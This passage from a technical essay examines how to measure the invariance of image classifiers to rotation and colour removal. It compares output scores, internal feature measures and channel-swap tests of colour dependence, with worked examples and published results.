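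For rotation, the linear correlation between accuracy and effective invariance was above 0.915 on the main test sets, and the rank correlation was above 0.875. For grey-scale copies, the corresponding figures were above 0.84 and 0.82. The grey-scale correlation was strongest on the artistic renditions, where colours are often unusual. The linear correlations use accuracy a on the scale log(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%.

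The trend was less orderly on the hardest images. On the misclassified photographs and the blurred images, 83 of the models had accuracies below 20%. Linear correlations stayed near 0.88 or above, but rank correlations ranged from about 0.70 to 0.86. Most of the standard models clustered at low accuracy, and the models trained on more data formed much of the visible line.

The new score, effective invariance, did better than JS. A lower JS means more invariance, so its correlation with accuracy should be negative. It was −0.86 on the validation images but −0.17, +0.13 and −0.30 on three harder test sets, where the correlation for effective invariance stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Deng and colleagues attribute the weak JS correlations to flat probability vectors. A weak model spreads its probabilities across the classes for most hard images. Those probabilities can change only a little, so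 JS is low and the model looks invariant.

They also tried accuracy drop as a measure of invariance, but it correlated poorly with accuracy on the harder sets. One would expect this if many models' accuracy was already too low to drop much.

### How much of the score is confidence?

A simple check is to compare the predictions for an image and an unchanged copy of it. The two predictions are identical, so agreement is 100% and JS is 0. But effective invariance is √(p̂ · p̂) = p̂, so a network with a mean confidence of 0.75 scores 0.75 even though the images are the same.

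This could account for some of the correlation with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated network is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other confidence level, so its mean confidence equals its accuracy. Across a group of such networks, effective invariance would correlate perfectly with accuracy even if the images were left unaltered.

Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, and when Deng and colleagues tested confidence by itself, it correlated with accuracy on the validation images but not strongly on the harder sets. Confidence therefore can't be the whole explanation. Agreement by itself also did somewhat worse than the combined score on the harder sets. Both components evidently help predict accuracy, but that doesn't make their combination a better measure of invariance.

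The combined score can also hide a large difference in behaviour. A score of 0.63 could come from a network that keeps its answer on 70% of images with a confidence of 0.9, or from one that keeps it on 90% with a confidence of 0.7. The first network changes its answer three times as often. Reporting agreement and confidence separately would show the difference.

Confidence can change while every prediction stays the same. In the earlier example, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave a top probability of 0.84. Doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 raises it to 0.98. Doubling a network's raw scores for every image therefore raises its effective invariance but leaves its agreement unchanged. Some of the 150 models were trained with label smoothing, which discourages very high confidence, so their effective invariance scores are not strictly comparable with the rest.

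In *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) tested whether confidence is needed. Their models label each pixel of a medical or microscope image, and they wanted to find the best model for a new, unlabelled dataset. They added noise to the images and ranked the models by effective invariance and by a version of agreement. For mitochondria, the rank correlations with true performance were 0.77 for effective invariance and 0.71 for agreement. For cell nuclei, they were 0.62 and 0.69. Agreement did better overall on three-dimensional dental scans, which the researchers think is probably because the models were poorly calibrated there. On this evidence, including confidence makes little difference when there are many pixels to compare, and it can make the ranking worse when the confidences are unreliable.

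### Networks that don't respond to the image

A network that labels every photograph "dog" has an agreement of 100%. If its confidence is always 0.99, it also has a JS close to 0 and an effective invariance of 0.99. These scores correctly measure the network's invariance, but high invariance doesn't mean that the network is good.

Less extreme cases occur in real experiments. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each output was from the average over all the rotations. Untrained networks with random weights scored as more invariant than networks trained on handwritten digits, including networks built for rotation. The researchers suspect that an untrained network hardly responds to its input. Including confidence would help with untrained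 networks, which usually give nearly flat probabilities and so get a low effective invariance, but not with the confident "dog" classifier.

Talks and colleagues met a similar problem with models that labelled every pixel as foreground or every pixel as background. They also found models that consistently marked the wrong structures as mitochondria. They suggest also checking how varied the predictions are, which should catch the first kind of failure but not necessarily the second. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) develops a score that combines confidence with the spread of predictions over the classes. However, the score becomes inaccurate when the test set is strongly imbalanced. A test on a single class is as imbalanced as possible, and a good network should give nearly all of its images the same label.

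### Scores for a single class

Deng and colleagues report one score per model, but the question about strawberries and lifeboats requires one score per class. Each point in their main plots is a model, so a strong correlation there doesn't imply that a single network recognises classes with higher scores more accurately.

Measuring agreement for one class also requires deciding which images belong to it. Grouping them by true label is simplest, but it requires labels, which comparing predictions otherwise doesn't. Talks and colleagues instead group by prediction, counting every pixel that the network assigns to the class in either the original or the altered image. To apply this to whole images, if a network labels 45 originals and 25 grey copies as lemons, and 20 images are in both sets, then there are 50 different images and agreement for "lemon" is 20/50, or 40%. That figure describes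 how the network uses the label "lemon", and some of those images may not contain any lemons.

Differences in confidence are a bigger problem when comparing classes than when comparing whole models. A network may have low confidence when classifying similar dog breeds. Suppose it keeps its answer on 90% of the images of one breed with a confidence of 0.55, and on 55% of lifeboat images with a confidence of 0.95. The effective invariance is then about 0.50 for the breed and 0.52 for lifeboats. One could divide each score by the class's mean confidence on the untouched images. If confidence is the same throughout each class, this gives 0.90 and 0.55, the shares of images on which the network kept its answer.

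The samples are also much smaller. With 50 images and a true agreement of 80%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 for the full set of 50,000. Comparing predictions keeps losses and gains from cancelling out, but it can't make up for a shortage of images.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, measured invariance class by class, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions for original and altered images. They trained networks on rotated Japanese characters, with 4,828 examples in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. Every class had been rotated in the same way, but the networks were less invariant on the smaller classes, which a single score per model would not have shown.

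### The rotation consistency index

A measure from 2026 works on the raw scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Karella, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal*, define the *rotation consistency index* as

RCI = ‖z_rot − z_upright‖₂

where z_upright and z_rot are the raw scores for an image and its rotated copy. To compute it, subtract the two sets of scores, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Despite the name, a *lower* value means more consistency.

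They used it to compare their own network, which is designed to be invariant to rotation, with an established equivariant design. Some of the results were:

| Images | Accuracy, invariant (%) | RCI, invariant | Accuracy, equivariant (%) | RCI, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits (MNIST-Rot-Test) | 99.42 | 0.01 | 97.20 | 0.89 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 85.77 | 1.66 | 84.02 | 5.13 |
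| Electron microscopy (NFFA) | 87.02 | 0.01 | 87.32 | 1.23 |
| Galaxies (Galaxy Zoo) | 83.30 | 0.27 | 84.39 | 0.82 |

The invariant network was more consistent on all eight datasets, but about one point less accurate on the galaxies. Building in invariance can therefore make a network more consistent without making it more accurate. Deng and colleagues had warned that networks of this kind might not follow the trend they reported.

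The index has no fixed scale. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 4, 2 and 1, yet the index between them is √3, about 1.7. With two classes, changing the scores from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1) reverses the prediction, but the index is only 0.14. The values for aerial scenes and digits are therefore not comparable, and even on a single dataset, a difference between two networks' values may partly reflect the size of their scores.

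Doubling all of a network's raw scores doesn't change its predictions, so its prediction agreement stays the same. But it doubles the network's rotation consistency index, which makes the network look less invariant, and raises its effective invariance, which makes it look more invariant.

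## The case for looking inside the network

Accuracy and prediction agreement use only the network's output, but people usually run these tests to learn about its features. For instance, they want to know whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes, and whether it still does so when the image is rotated. On the third view of the evidence, supporting a claim about features requires measuring them, because different processes inside a network can produce the same output.

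### Four detectors and one score

Suppose one layer has four units that respond to keys, one each for upright keys and keys turned clockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The class score for "key" is the sum of their responses. An upright key gives the responses (1, 0, 0, 0). Turning the key clockwise by 90 degrees changes them to (0, 1, 0, 0), but the score is 1 both times.

If the other class scores also stay the same, every measure of the output will indicate perfect invariance, with prediction agreement at 100% and both the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the rotation consistency index at 0. But the four units, which are the network's key features, all depend on orientation, and only their sum is invariant. The first unit has gone from its full response to none.

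If the third unit is weak, the network will recognise keys at every orientation except upside down. Someone building a new classifier to report which way up a key is can use the four units, but not their sum.

A small change in the responses can also change the prediction. Suppose "key" scores 1.00 and "corkscrew" 0.99. In a grey copy, the first unit's response falls from 1.00 to 0.98 and no other unit's response changes. The network now predicts "corkscrew", so agreement and effective invariance are both 0 for this image. The distance between the two sets of responses is only 0.02. For the quarter turn, the distance was √2 (about 1.41), roughly seventy times as large, yet the prediction stayed the same. Whether the prediction changes therefore depends on how close the scores were as well as on how much the responses changed.

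### Firing rates

According to Quiroga and colleagues, the first measure of invariance inside a network came from Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. It treats a unit as firing or not firing. As Ohn (2016) explains in seminar slides with the same title, unit i fires on input x if

sᵢhᵢ(x) > tᵢ

where hᵢ(x) is the unit's response, tᵢ is a threshold, and sᵢ is either 1 or −1, so that a strongly negative response can also count as firing. The *global firing rate* G is the share of all inputs on which the unit fires. For the *local firing rate* L, one takes the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, transforms them step by step, and records the share of the transformed inputs on which it still fires. The unit's invariance score is L/G.

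Goodfellow and colleagues set each threshold so that G is 0.01. This prevents a unit from scoring high just by being active all the time, since its threshold rises until only its strongest 1% of responses count. A unit that still fires on every transformed copy gets the maximum score of 1/0.01, or 100. A unit that fires on transformed copies no more often than on random input scores 1. The first key detector fires at one orientation out of four, so it would score 0.25/0.01, or 25.

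To score a whole network, they averaged the scores of only the top-scoring 1% of units in its deepest layer, reasoning that different units may be invariant to different transformations. Quiroga and colleagues object that there is no method for choosing this percentage and no justification for using 1%.

The networks of 2009 were mostly unlike the classifiers considered here. Many were stacked autoencoders, which learn without labels by reproducing their input. Goodfellow and colleagues found that features in these networks became modestly more invariant with depth. Another version of the abstract of *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* makes the stronger claim of invariance to increasingly complex transformations. Neither version supports strong conclusions about a network trained with labels on ImageNet.

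### A map between two sets of features

A score for single units can't detect the pattern in the key example, where the response moves from one unit to the next. Lenc and Vedaldi's *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2015) looks for such patterns. As Quiroga and colleagues describe the method, it takes the features F(x) that a layer computes for an image and searches for a map M that makes

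F(T(x)) ≈ M(F(x))

for many images x. Training finds the map for each layer separately. If one map fits well for all the images, the layer is approximately equivariant. If the map is also close to the identity, which leaves everything as it is, the layer is approximately invariant.

For the key detectors, the map is

M(a, b, c, d) = (d, a, b, c)

This map fits perfectly, so the four units together are equivariant, but they are not invariant because the map is far from the identity. The method can therefore test equivariance and invariance separately, which the class score can't do. According to Quiroga and colleagues, its drawbacks are that it assumes a particular form for the map, requires a round of training for every layer, and gives results that are hard to interpret.

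In *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Motyka (2022) avoids the training by looking for matches directly. Motyka rotates each feature map for the original image and compares it with the map that the same filter produces for the rotated image. The average match is called *channel equivariance*. For *layer equivariance*, Motyka compares the rotated map with the best match from any filter in the layer. A layer of key detectors would score low on channel equivariance and high on layer equivariance.

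The thesis measures matches by correlation. Earlier studies often used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and tends to be high when both lists have a large positive average. In a test network, cosine similarity scores had a correlation of 0.63 with response size, compared with 0.11 for correlation-based scores.

In networks trained on ImageNet, layer equivariance for quarter turns was clearly higher than channel equivariance in the early layers. This suggests that the networks had learned rotated versions of the same filter, as in the key example. Some of the gap could be due to chance, since the best match out of hundreds usually beats a single comparison. But the gap almost disappeared in the late layers, which usually have the most filters to choose from, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

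The networks whose internal features were most equivariant to rotation did not have the most invariant outputs. Inception-v3 had the highest equivariance in the layers before the final pooling and the lowest invariance at the output. Two large EfficientNets, which are also convolutional, and a vision transformer had low internal equivariance and the highest invariance at the output. The comparison covers only a few networks, but it is enough to show that one can't infer either property from the other.

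### Colour-sensitive units in VGG-19

Motyka's method doesn't work for colour, because it has to apply the same transformation to the image and to the feature map, and a feature map has no hue to remove. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk used a simpler measure for colour in 2017, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*. They ran VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014, on colour photographs and their grey copies, and computed a colour sensitivity for each unit j:

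Cⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ aⱼ(xᵢ) − (1/N) Σᵢ aⱼ(gᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the unit's response (averaged over all positions if the unit produces a map), xᵢ is a colour image, and gᵢ is its grey copy. They called a unit colour-sensitive if |Cⱼ| was more than twice the standard deviation of C in its layer. By this rule, about 7.1% of the units in each layer were colour-sensitive.

Cⱼ is the difference between a unit's average response to the colour images and its average response to their grey copies, so opposite changes on different images cancel out. Suppose a unit's responses to four colour images are 3, 1, 3 and 1, and its responses to the grey copies are 1, 3, 1 and 3. Every response changes by 2, but both averages are 2, so Cⱼ is 0.

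This is quite likely to happen with some of the units that the researchers describe. They showed the network 100 plain images, each filled with a single hue, and found one unit that responded to almost every hue except one. Removing the colour from a photograph dominated by that hue could raise the unit's response, while removing other colours could lower it. Averaging the absolute changes would fix this:

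Dⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ |aⱼ(xᵢ) − aⱼ(gᵢ)|

In the example with four images, Dⱼ is 2. Dⱼ is never smaller than the absolute value of Cⱼ, so a unit with a large Cⱼ does respond differently to grey images. We can infer very little from a small Cⱼ about whether a unit responds differently.

The threshold is a bigger problem for the figure of 7.1%. Suppose removing colour affects every unit in one layer ten times as strongly as the corresponding unit in another. The standard deviation, and therefore the threshold, is also ten times larger, so the same share of units passes in both layers. If the values of C in a layer follow a normal distribution centred on zero, about 4.6% of them will pass, however large the effect of colour is.

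The rule can even miss every unit that colour affects. If removing colour raises half the units' responses by exactly 1 and lowers the other half's by exactly 1, the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is 2, so no unit counts as colour-sensitive. When the values centre on zero, which the researchers found was roughly true in a late layer, no distribution can put more than 25% of units beyond the threshold. So the steady 7.1% mostly reflects the rule, along with a similar spread of values in each layer. It doesn't show that the same share of units in every layer of VGG-19 is sensitive to colour.

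Engilberge and colleagues also report that units become less colour-sensitive and more class-specific with depth. They based the first finding on each layer's average colour sensitivity, measured in raw units of response, and did not adjust for differences in response size between layers. If responses in a late layer are half as large as in an early one, and removing colour changes both by 10%, the average change will be half as large in the late layer. Colour may well matter less to the deeper units of VGG-19, but the unscaled averages are not enough to establish this.

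The finding on classes is more secure. For each colour-sensitive unit, the researchers added up its responses to the images of each class and divided each sum by the total for all classes, giving shares that sum to 1. The unit's *skewness* is the standard deviation of these shares divided by the largest value it could have. It is 0 if all classes have equal shares and 1 if one class accounts for the whole response. Doubling all of a unit's responses leaves its skewness unchanged, so one can compare layers. Skewness rose with depth, but this result covers only the units that passed the threshold.

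The skewness was also modest. The researchers single out a late unit whose strongest responses all came from photographs of yellow buses. Its skewness was 0.22, compared with around 0.12 for most of their other examples. With 20 classes, a skewness of 0.22 means that no class can account for more than about 26% of the unit's total response, so at least 74% of its activity came from images of classes other than buses. This is a good reason to be cautious about naming a unit after its top few images, as Alsallakh and colleagues did with the strawberry units.

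### Normalised variance

Quiroga and colleagues designed their 2023 measure to allow comparisons between layers. For one unit, they make a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation, and fill it with the unit's responses. A very small table might look like this:

| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4 | 6 |
| Image B | 10 | 12 |

The *transformation variance* is the variance within each row, averaged over the rows. Here it is 2. The *sample variance* is the variance within each column, averaged over the columns, which is 18. The *normalised variance* is the first divided by the second:

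NV = 2/18 ≈ 0.11

A value of 0 means that the unit is invariant. Below 1, turning an image changes the response less than switching to another image does, and above 1 it changes the response more. The division removes the effect of the overall size of a layer's responses. This was necessary even in the small networks that the researchers trained on handwritten digits and on tiny photographs, where the undivided variances differed greatly between layers.

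The measure gives a sensible result for a single key detector. Suppose half the test images show an upright key and the rest show no key. Over the four orientations, the first unit's responses to a key are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.25. Its responses to the other images are all 0, so the transformation variance is 0.125. In the upright column, half the responses are 1 and half are 0, so the variance is about 0.25. The other three columns contain only zeros, so the sample variance is about 0.0625. The normalised variance is therefore 2, which correctly marks the unit as far from invariant. The sum of the four units has a normalised variance of 0. But the four separate values do not show that the units form a complete set, and the researchers leave measures for groups of units to future work.

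To validate the measure, researchers trained networks with increasing amounts of augmentation and checked whether the normalised variance fell. It fell mostly in the last few layers, where each unit receives input from the whole layer below. Training the same design 30 times from different random starts gave nearly the same average for each layer. However, the pattern changed with the dataset and the transformation, so a result for rotated digits may not hold for rotated photographs.

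Their version of the 2009 firing measure failed this test and often gave lower invariance scores to networks trained with more augmentation. This isn't quite a fair test of the original measure, because they saved computing time by estimating the thresholds on the assumption that responses are normally distributed. Their formula also averages over any set of images, while Ohn's account uses only those that activate the unit strongly.

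They also tried a standard significance test for each unit, with invariance as the starting assumption, and it rejected invariance for almost all of them. This is expected because hardly any unit in a trained network is exactly invariant, and a test with enough images will detect even a tiny departure.

Measuring a network's responses takes fewer images than measuring its predictions. With 24 images and 24 transformations, the normalised variance was within 10.6% of its value for 2,304 of each. Each image provides more information because a response can change by a little or a lot, whereas a prediction is only right or wrong.

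Applying the measure to one class at a time can make a unit look less invariant than it would over a mixed set of images. Strawberry photographs, for example, resemble one another, so a unit for red objects will respond strongly to nearly all of them. The sample variance, which the measure divides by, will therefore be small.

### Stable predictions without orderly features

Augmentation made individual units more invariant in the networks of Quiroga and colleagues, but scores for single units can't detect an orderly change across a whole group. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, looked for such a change and also measured how stable the predictions were. They compared three versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022. One was the standard network, another had quarter turns added to its training images, and the third had equivariance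 to quarter turns built in. An appendix gives two figures for each:

| Network | Predictions unchanged by quarter turns (%) | Feature variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66 | 28 |
| With rotation augmentation | 90 | 37 |
| Equivariant by design | 69 | 96 |

The first column shows prediction agreement. After training with rotation augmentation, the network kept its predicted class for 90% of images when they were rotated, but the augmentation lowered its accuracy.

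The second column measures how well a single linear map can predict the features of a turned image from the features of the original. In the usual formula, the share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖F(T(xᵢ)) − M F(xᵢ)‖² / Σᵢ ‖F(T(xᵢ)) − F̄‖²

where M is the linear map and F̄ is the average of the turned images' features. A score of 100% means that the map predicts every turned image's features exactly. At 37%, most of the variation between turned images is left over after the map has done its best.

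Perfectly invariant features would score 100%, because the identity map would predict them exactly. The augmented network's score of 37% therefore means that its features were neither invariant nor equivariant in a way that a linear map can describe. It does not mean that 37% of the features were equivariant or that 63% of them changed.

Hölzl and colleagues conclude that augmentation makes the network's behaviour invariant without giving its features a matching structure. The figures fit that conclusion, since augmentation raised agreement by 24 points but explained variance by only 9. However, the features might still change in an orderly way that isn't linear. Much of the leftover variation may also have no effect on the final classifier. If the classifier receives 768 features, the number ConvNeXt produces here, and computes a weighted sum for each of 100 classes, the features can change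 in at least 668 independent directions without altering any class score. The researchers could check this by fitting the map to the class scores as well. They also don't say which dataset these figures come from, so it is unclear how far the results generalise.

The equivariant network has the opposite result, and its design closely resembles the key example. Its features come in four blocks, one for each orientation, and a quarter turn moves the contents of each block to the next. A linear map can therefore predict nearly all of the change. Yet the network kept only 69% of its predictions, because its final classifier has separate weights for each block:

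score = W₀z₀ + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + W₃z₃

If all four sets of weights were equal, the score would depend only on the sum of the blocks, so it would be invariant, like the score for "key". Training didn't make them equal, and when Hölzl and colleagues replaced the four sets with their average, accuracy fell by 9.19 points in networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 points in networks first trained on ImageNet. The trained classifiers evidently used orientation, although some of the loss may come from altering the weights after training.

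### Reading the angle from the features

Another way to look for orientation in a network's features is to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the features as input while the network stays fixed. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* applies this method to four vision encoders, the networks that turn images into features for larger models. The probe receives the features of a handwritten character and of its rotated copy, and chooses the rotation angle from nine options between 10 and 90 degrees. The test characters come from scripts that were not in the probe's training data.

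Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Accuracy was 78.3% with features from SigLIP, 83.1% with CLIP, 83.3% with the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 93.3% with DINOv2. Rotations of 90 degrees were the easiest, with at least 99% accuracy for every encoder, and rotations of 40 or 50 degrees were usually the hardest.

So all four encoders' features contain information about rotation, even though the features of a character and its rotated copy are often similar overall. High similarity is therefore weak evidence of invariance. For example, if two features change from (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.9) as the angle increases, the cosine similarity between those two vectors is still above 0.99, but the angle can be determined from the second feature.

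A successful probe also doesn't show that the rest of the model uses the information. The full Qwen2.5-VL-7B model, which has the same encoder, scored 50.7%, little better than guessing, when asked whether one character was a rotated copy of another. The paper attributes this to the language part of the model, but the model's task was also different from the probe's. The probe had training examples and only had to find the angle for pairs that matched, while the model had to decide whether a pair matched. Changing the network, as Hölzl and colleagues did when they averaged the classifier's weights, gives better evidence that it uses the information. The probe results are also limited to black characters on a white background, which have none of the shading or scenery that might reveal the orientation of a photograph.

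### Features that respond to too little

Besides changing when the output doesn't, features can also stay the same when they should change. Jacobsen and colleagues discussed this problem in 2019 as *excessive invariance*. For example, a network that adds up detectors for all four orientations of a handwritten 6 will have trouble telling a 6 from a 9, since one looks much like the other upside down. This network would still get an excellent score on a test with rotated copies.

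Tests with transformed copies can't detect the problem because they only compare images that should get the same label. One also needs to look for images that should get different labels but produce the same features. Feather and colleagues worked with such images in 2023 and called them *model metamers*, meaning different images that produce the same responses in some layer of a network. The term comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same to an observer.

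Converting images to grey produces simple metamers. For a network that receives only grey images, the red patch and the green background described earlier are identical, so the network cannot learn to tell them apart.

A network that receives colour images has metamers too. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three channels contains 150,528 numbers, and ConvNeXt reduces them to 768 features. To a first approximation, that leaves at least 149,760 independent ways to change the image slightly without changing the features. One can find a metamer by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's responses match those for a chosen photograph. If the result looks like the same object to a person, the network has discarded only details that people don't need either. If it looks like something else, or like nothing at all, the network recognises the object in a different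 way from people, even if its labels are usually right.

Discarding orientation can also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Hölzl and colleagues built a version of their equivariant network that converts the four blocks into features that don't change under quarter turns. Across nine datasets, it was on average 4.97 points less accurate than the version that kept the blocks, which had the same number of weights. The gap was 0.3 points for photographs of food and 10.8 points for photographs of scenes. The invariant version used these features from the start of training, so its lower accuracy can't be a side effect of altering a finished classifier.

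### Does the user need to know?

Someone who only needs reliable outputs may not care how the network produces them. If a parts-sorting machine labels keys correctly at every angle, it doesn't matter to its owner whether one unit or four recognise them. Output tests are also easier to run, because the tester doesn't need access to the network's internal responses, which companies often don't provide, or have to decide which layer to examine and how to scale its responses.

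Motyka found some support for this position. Across the ImageNet models, rotation equivariance in the layers before the final pooling had almost no correlation with accuracy (around 0.1). After the pooling, where the measure becomes one of invariance, the correlation was very high. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models, and the accuracy is for ordinary upright images. Still, a buyer choosing between those models would have learned little from their equivariance before the pooling.

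The reply works only for claims about outputs. The claim that a network has learned what a key looks like regardless of orientation is about its features, and it would be false of the network with four detectors, even though that network would pass every output test. Users may also want to reuse the features for a different task, such as working out how a robot should grip the key. A network that has discarded the orientation is useless for that, however reliable its labels are.

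The case is less clear for users who worry about untested images. If the third key detector is weak, a test that only turns images by 90 degrees will miss the problem. Inspecting the four units might reveal it, but testing all three quarter turns would also find it, with much less work.

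## Whether a drop on grey images shows that a class depends on colour

If a network labels most lifeboats correctly in colour but few in grey, there are at least three possible reasons. The network may have treated orange as evidence of a lifeboat. The conversion to grey may have erased the outline that separated the boat from the water. Or the network may do badly on grey images in general, because nearly all its training photographs were in colour.

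Saying that a class depends on colour usually means that the network uses the typical colour of the class's objects to recognise them. A drop on grey images supports this only if we can rule out lost outlines and unfamiliar input as causes. The absence of a drop does not rule out that the network uses colour, since another feature may be enough when colour is removed.

### A red fruit on a green leaf

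The red patch described earlier lost its outline in grey because the green behind it was equally bright. Image files usually store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255. On that scale the red is (255, 0, 0), the green is (0, 130, 0), and both become grey 76. Pure colours like these are rare in photographs, but duller ones can match almost as closely. A strawberry red of (200, 30, 40) becomes 82 and a leaf green of (60, 100, 40) becomes 81, so a strawberry of that red would nearly disappear against the leaf.

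Converting an image to grey can remove an edge that the vertical-edge filter from the first section, with three rows of −1, 0, 1, would detect. Suppose the filter covers two columns of the pure green and, on the right, one column of the pure red. It gives 3 × 255 = 765 on the red channel and 3 × (−130) = −390 on the green channel. If it has the same weights for all three channels, the total is 375, which is a strong response. On the grey copy every pixel is 76, so the total is 0.

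This filter detects an outline. It treats the channels alike, so it doesn't respond more strongly to red than to other colours. A network could therefore recognise the fruit entirely by its shape and still fail on the grey copy, because it needs some difference in colour between fruit and leaf, even if the fruit isn't red.

A tester can check for lost outlines by making a second set of grey copies with a different formula, such as the plain average of the three channels. This average turns the pure red into 85 and the green into 43, which restores the boundary. If the network recognises the fruit in these copies but not in the standard ones, the lost outline was probably the cause. If it fails on both, the lost outline is a less likely explanation.

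Measuring how much edge structure survives the grey conversion would also help. Burgert and colleagues compared the edges in each image before and after the alterations they used to suppress texture and shape. Their main validation leaves out the grey conversion, so it doesn't measure how often grey copies lose an outline that matters.

### Giving objects the wrong colour

Another test keeps the colour information but makes it wrong. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) moved each pixel's green value into the red channel, its blue value into the green channel and its red value into the blue channel. The pure red above becomes (0, 0, 255), so strawberries turn blue, and the green becomes (130, 0, 0). The fruit still stands out from the leaf, and the equal-weight filter still gives 375.

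A hue shift also changes an image's colours, but by an adjustable amount. Hue is a colour's position on a circle that runs from red through green and blue back to red, and the tester moves every pixel's hue around the circle by the same angle. Red is usually at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. The swap that Singh and colleagues used is the same as a hue shift of 240 degrees.

Both alterations change brightness. By the standard weighted sum of the colour channels, the red fruit and the green leaf both had a brightness of 76. After the swap, the fruit has a brightness of 29 and the leaf 39. Burgert and colleagues say that shuffling the channels leaves intensity unchanged, which is true of the plain average of the channels but not of the weighted sum.

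Wrong colours can also cause errors on objects that a network recognises without colour. Suppose a network gives "strawberry" 3 points for the right shape, adds 2 if the object is red and subtracts 4 if it is blue, while the best competing class always gets 2 points. A strawberry then scores 5 in colour and 3 in grey, so the network classifies it correctly in both cases. Swapping the red and blue channels turns the strawberry blue and lowers its score to −1, so the network misclassifies it.

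This network's performance would not drop at all in the grey test, but it would fail completely in the swap test. Colour reliance covers both results. It is the extent to which performance depends on colour being present, which grey copies test, and on colour being natural, which swaps and hue shifts test.

The main tests differ as follows:

| Test | The object's usual colour | Boundaries between colours | Familiar to the network? |
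|---|---|---|---|
| Grey copies | Missing | Some disappear | No |
| Swapped channels | Wrong | Remain | No |
| Shifted hue | Wrong by a chosen amount | Remain | Depends on the angle |
| Grey training and grey testing | Missing | Some disappear | Yes |

Testing a network on both grey images and images with swapped colour channels is more informative than using either test alone. If accuracy on a class drops on grey images but not on images with swapped channels, the network probably doesn't rely on the object's usual colour. The conversion to grey may have removed an outline the network needs, or the network may respond to any strong colour. If accuracy drops in both tests for that class but not for others, the network most likely depends on the object's usual colour.

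Singh and colleagues ran the comparison on six datasets, including birds, flowers and pets. They trained convolutional networks on images in natural colours and tested them on natural images, grey images and images with swapped colour channels. Accuracy was highest on natural images, lower on grey ones and lowest on swapped ones, whether the networks were trained from scratch or first trained on ImageNet. The researchers conclude that incorrect colours reduce accuracy beyond the effect of losing the correct ones.

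However, the accuracies would be in the same order if the networks did worse on less familiar images. On one of the datasets, STL-10, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each altered set was from the natural training images, and found 0.06 for the grey images and 0.1 for the swapped ones. The swapped images were both more misleading and less familiar, so the order of the accuracies doesn't distinguish the two effects.

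Their comparison between datasets is more useful. Four network designs behaved similarly, but the drop on grey images was much larger for a set of 200 bird species than for a set of 37 pet breeds. The researchers suggest that the number of classes might explain this, though they did not test it. Plumage may also explain it, since many birds differ mainly in colour. Buhrmester and colleagues (2019) also linked dependence on colour to the dataset and class.

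### Class by class with swapped channels

ImageNet results for individual classes come from Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their main subject is a way of finding the parts of an image that support a prediction. The method gives every pixel a separate weight between 0 and 1 for each colour channel. It then searches for weights m that make

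φ(m · x) + λ Σ |m|

as small as possible. Here x is the image, φ is small if the network still gives the original class a high probability, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small weights. The result is a sparse image that keeps roughly what the network needs.

For VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, the sparse images of school buses were mostly yellow. Those of minivans consisted mainly of edges and didn't consistently keep the colour of the car. This suggested that yellow mattered for school buses, so the researchers tested it by swapping channels in two ways. Red became blue in one version and green in the other. They counted how many of the images that VGG16 had originally labelled correctly were still correct:

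| Class | Images correct before the swap | Still correct, average of two swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a reddish dog) | 31 | 0 |
| Potpie | 28 | 0 |
| Orange | 35 | 1.43 |
| Pizza | 35 | 1.43 |
| School bus | 42 | 8.33 |
| Minivan | 21 | 83.33 |
| Tractor | 37 | 95.95 |
| Weimaraner (a grey dog) | 44 | 96.59 |
| Sealyham terrier (a white dog) | 39 | 98.72 |
| Zebra | 47 | 100 |
| Electric fan | 37 | 100 |

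In 80 of the thousand classes, at least 75% of the images lost their correct label. Lost outlines probably don't explain this, because swapping keeps the boundaries between colours. Swapped images are also not too strange for the network in general, since it labelled nearly all the tractors correctly. A blue redbone is unfamiliar because its colour is wrong, and sensitivity to that is what people mean by dependence on colour.

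The classes at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. Swapping channels does not change a pixel whose three values are equal, so black, white and grey stay the same. In a picture of a zebra, only the surroundings change much. The same is true of white terriers and, to a large extent, grey Weimaraners. The network may well ignore colour in these classes, but the test is weak evidence of this because it hardly alters the animals. Tractors are better evidence because they usually have bright paint, which the swap changes.

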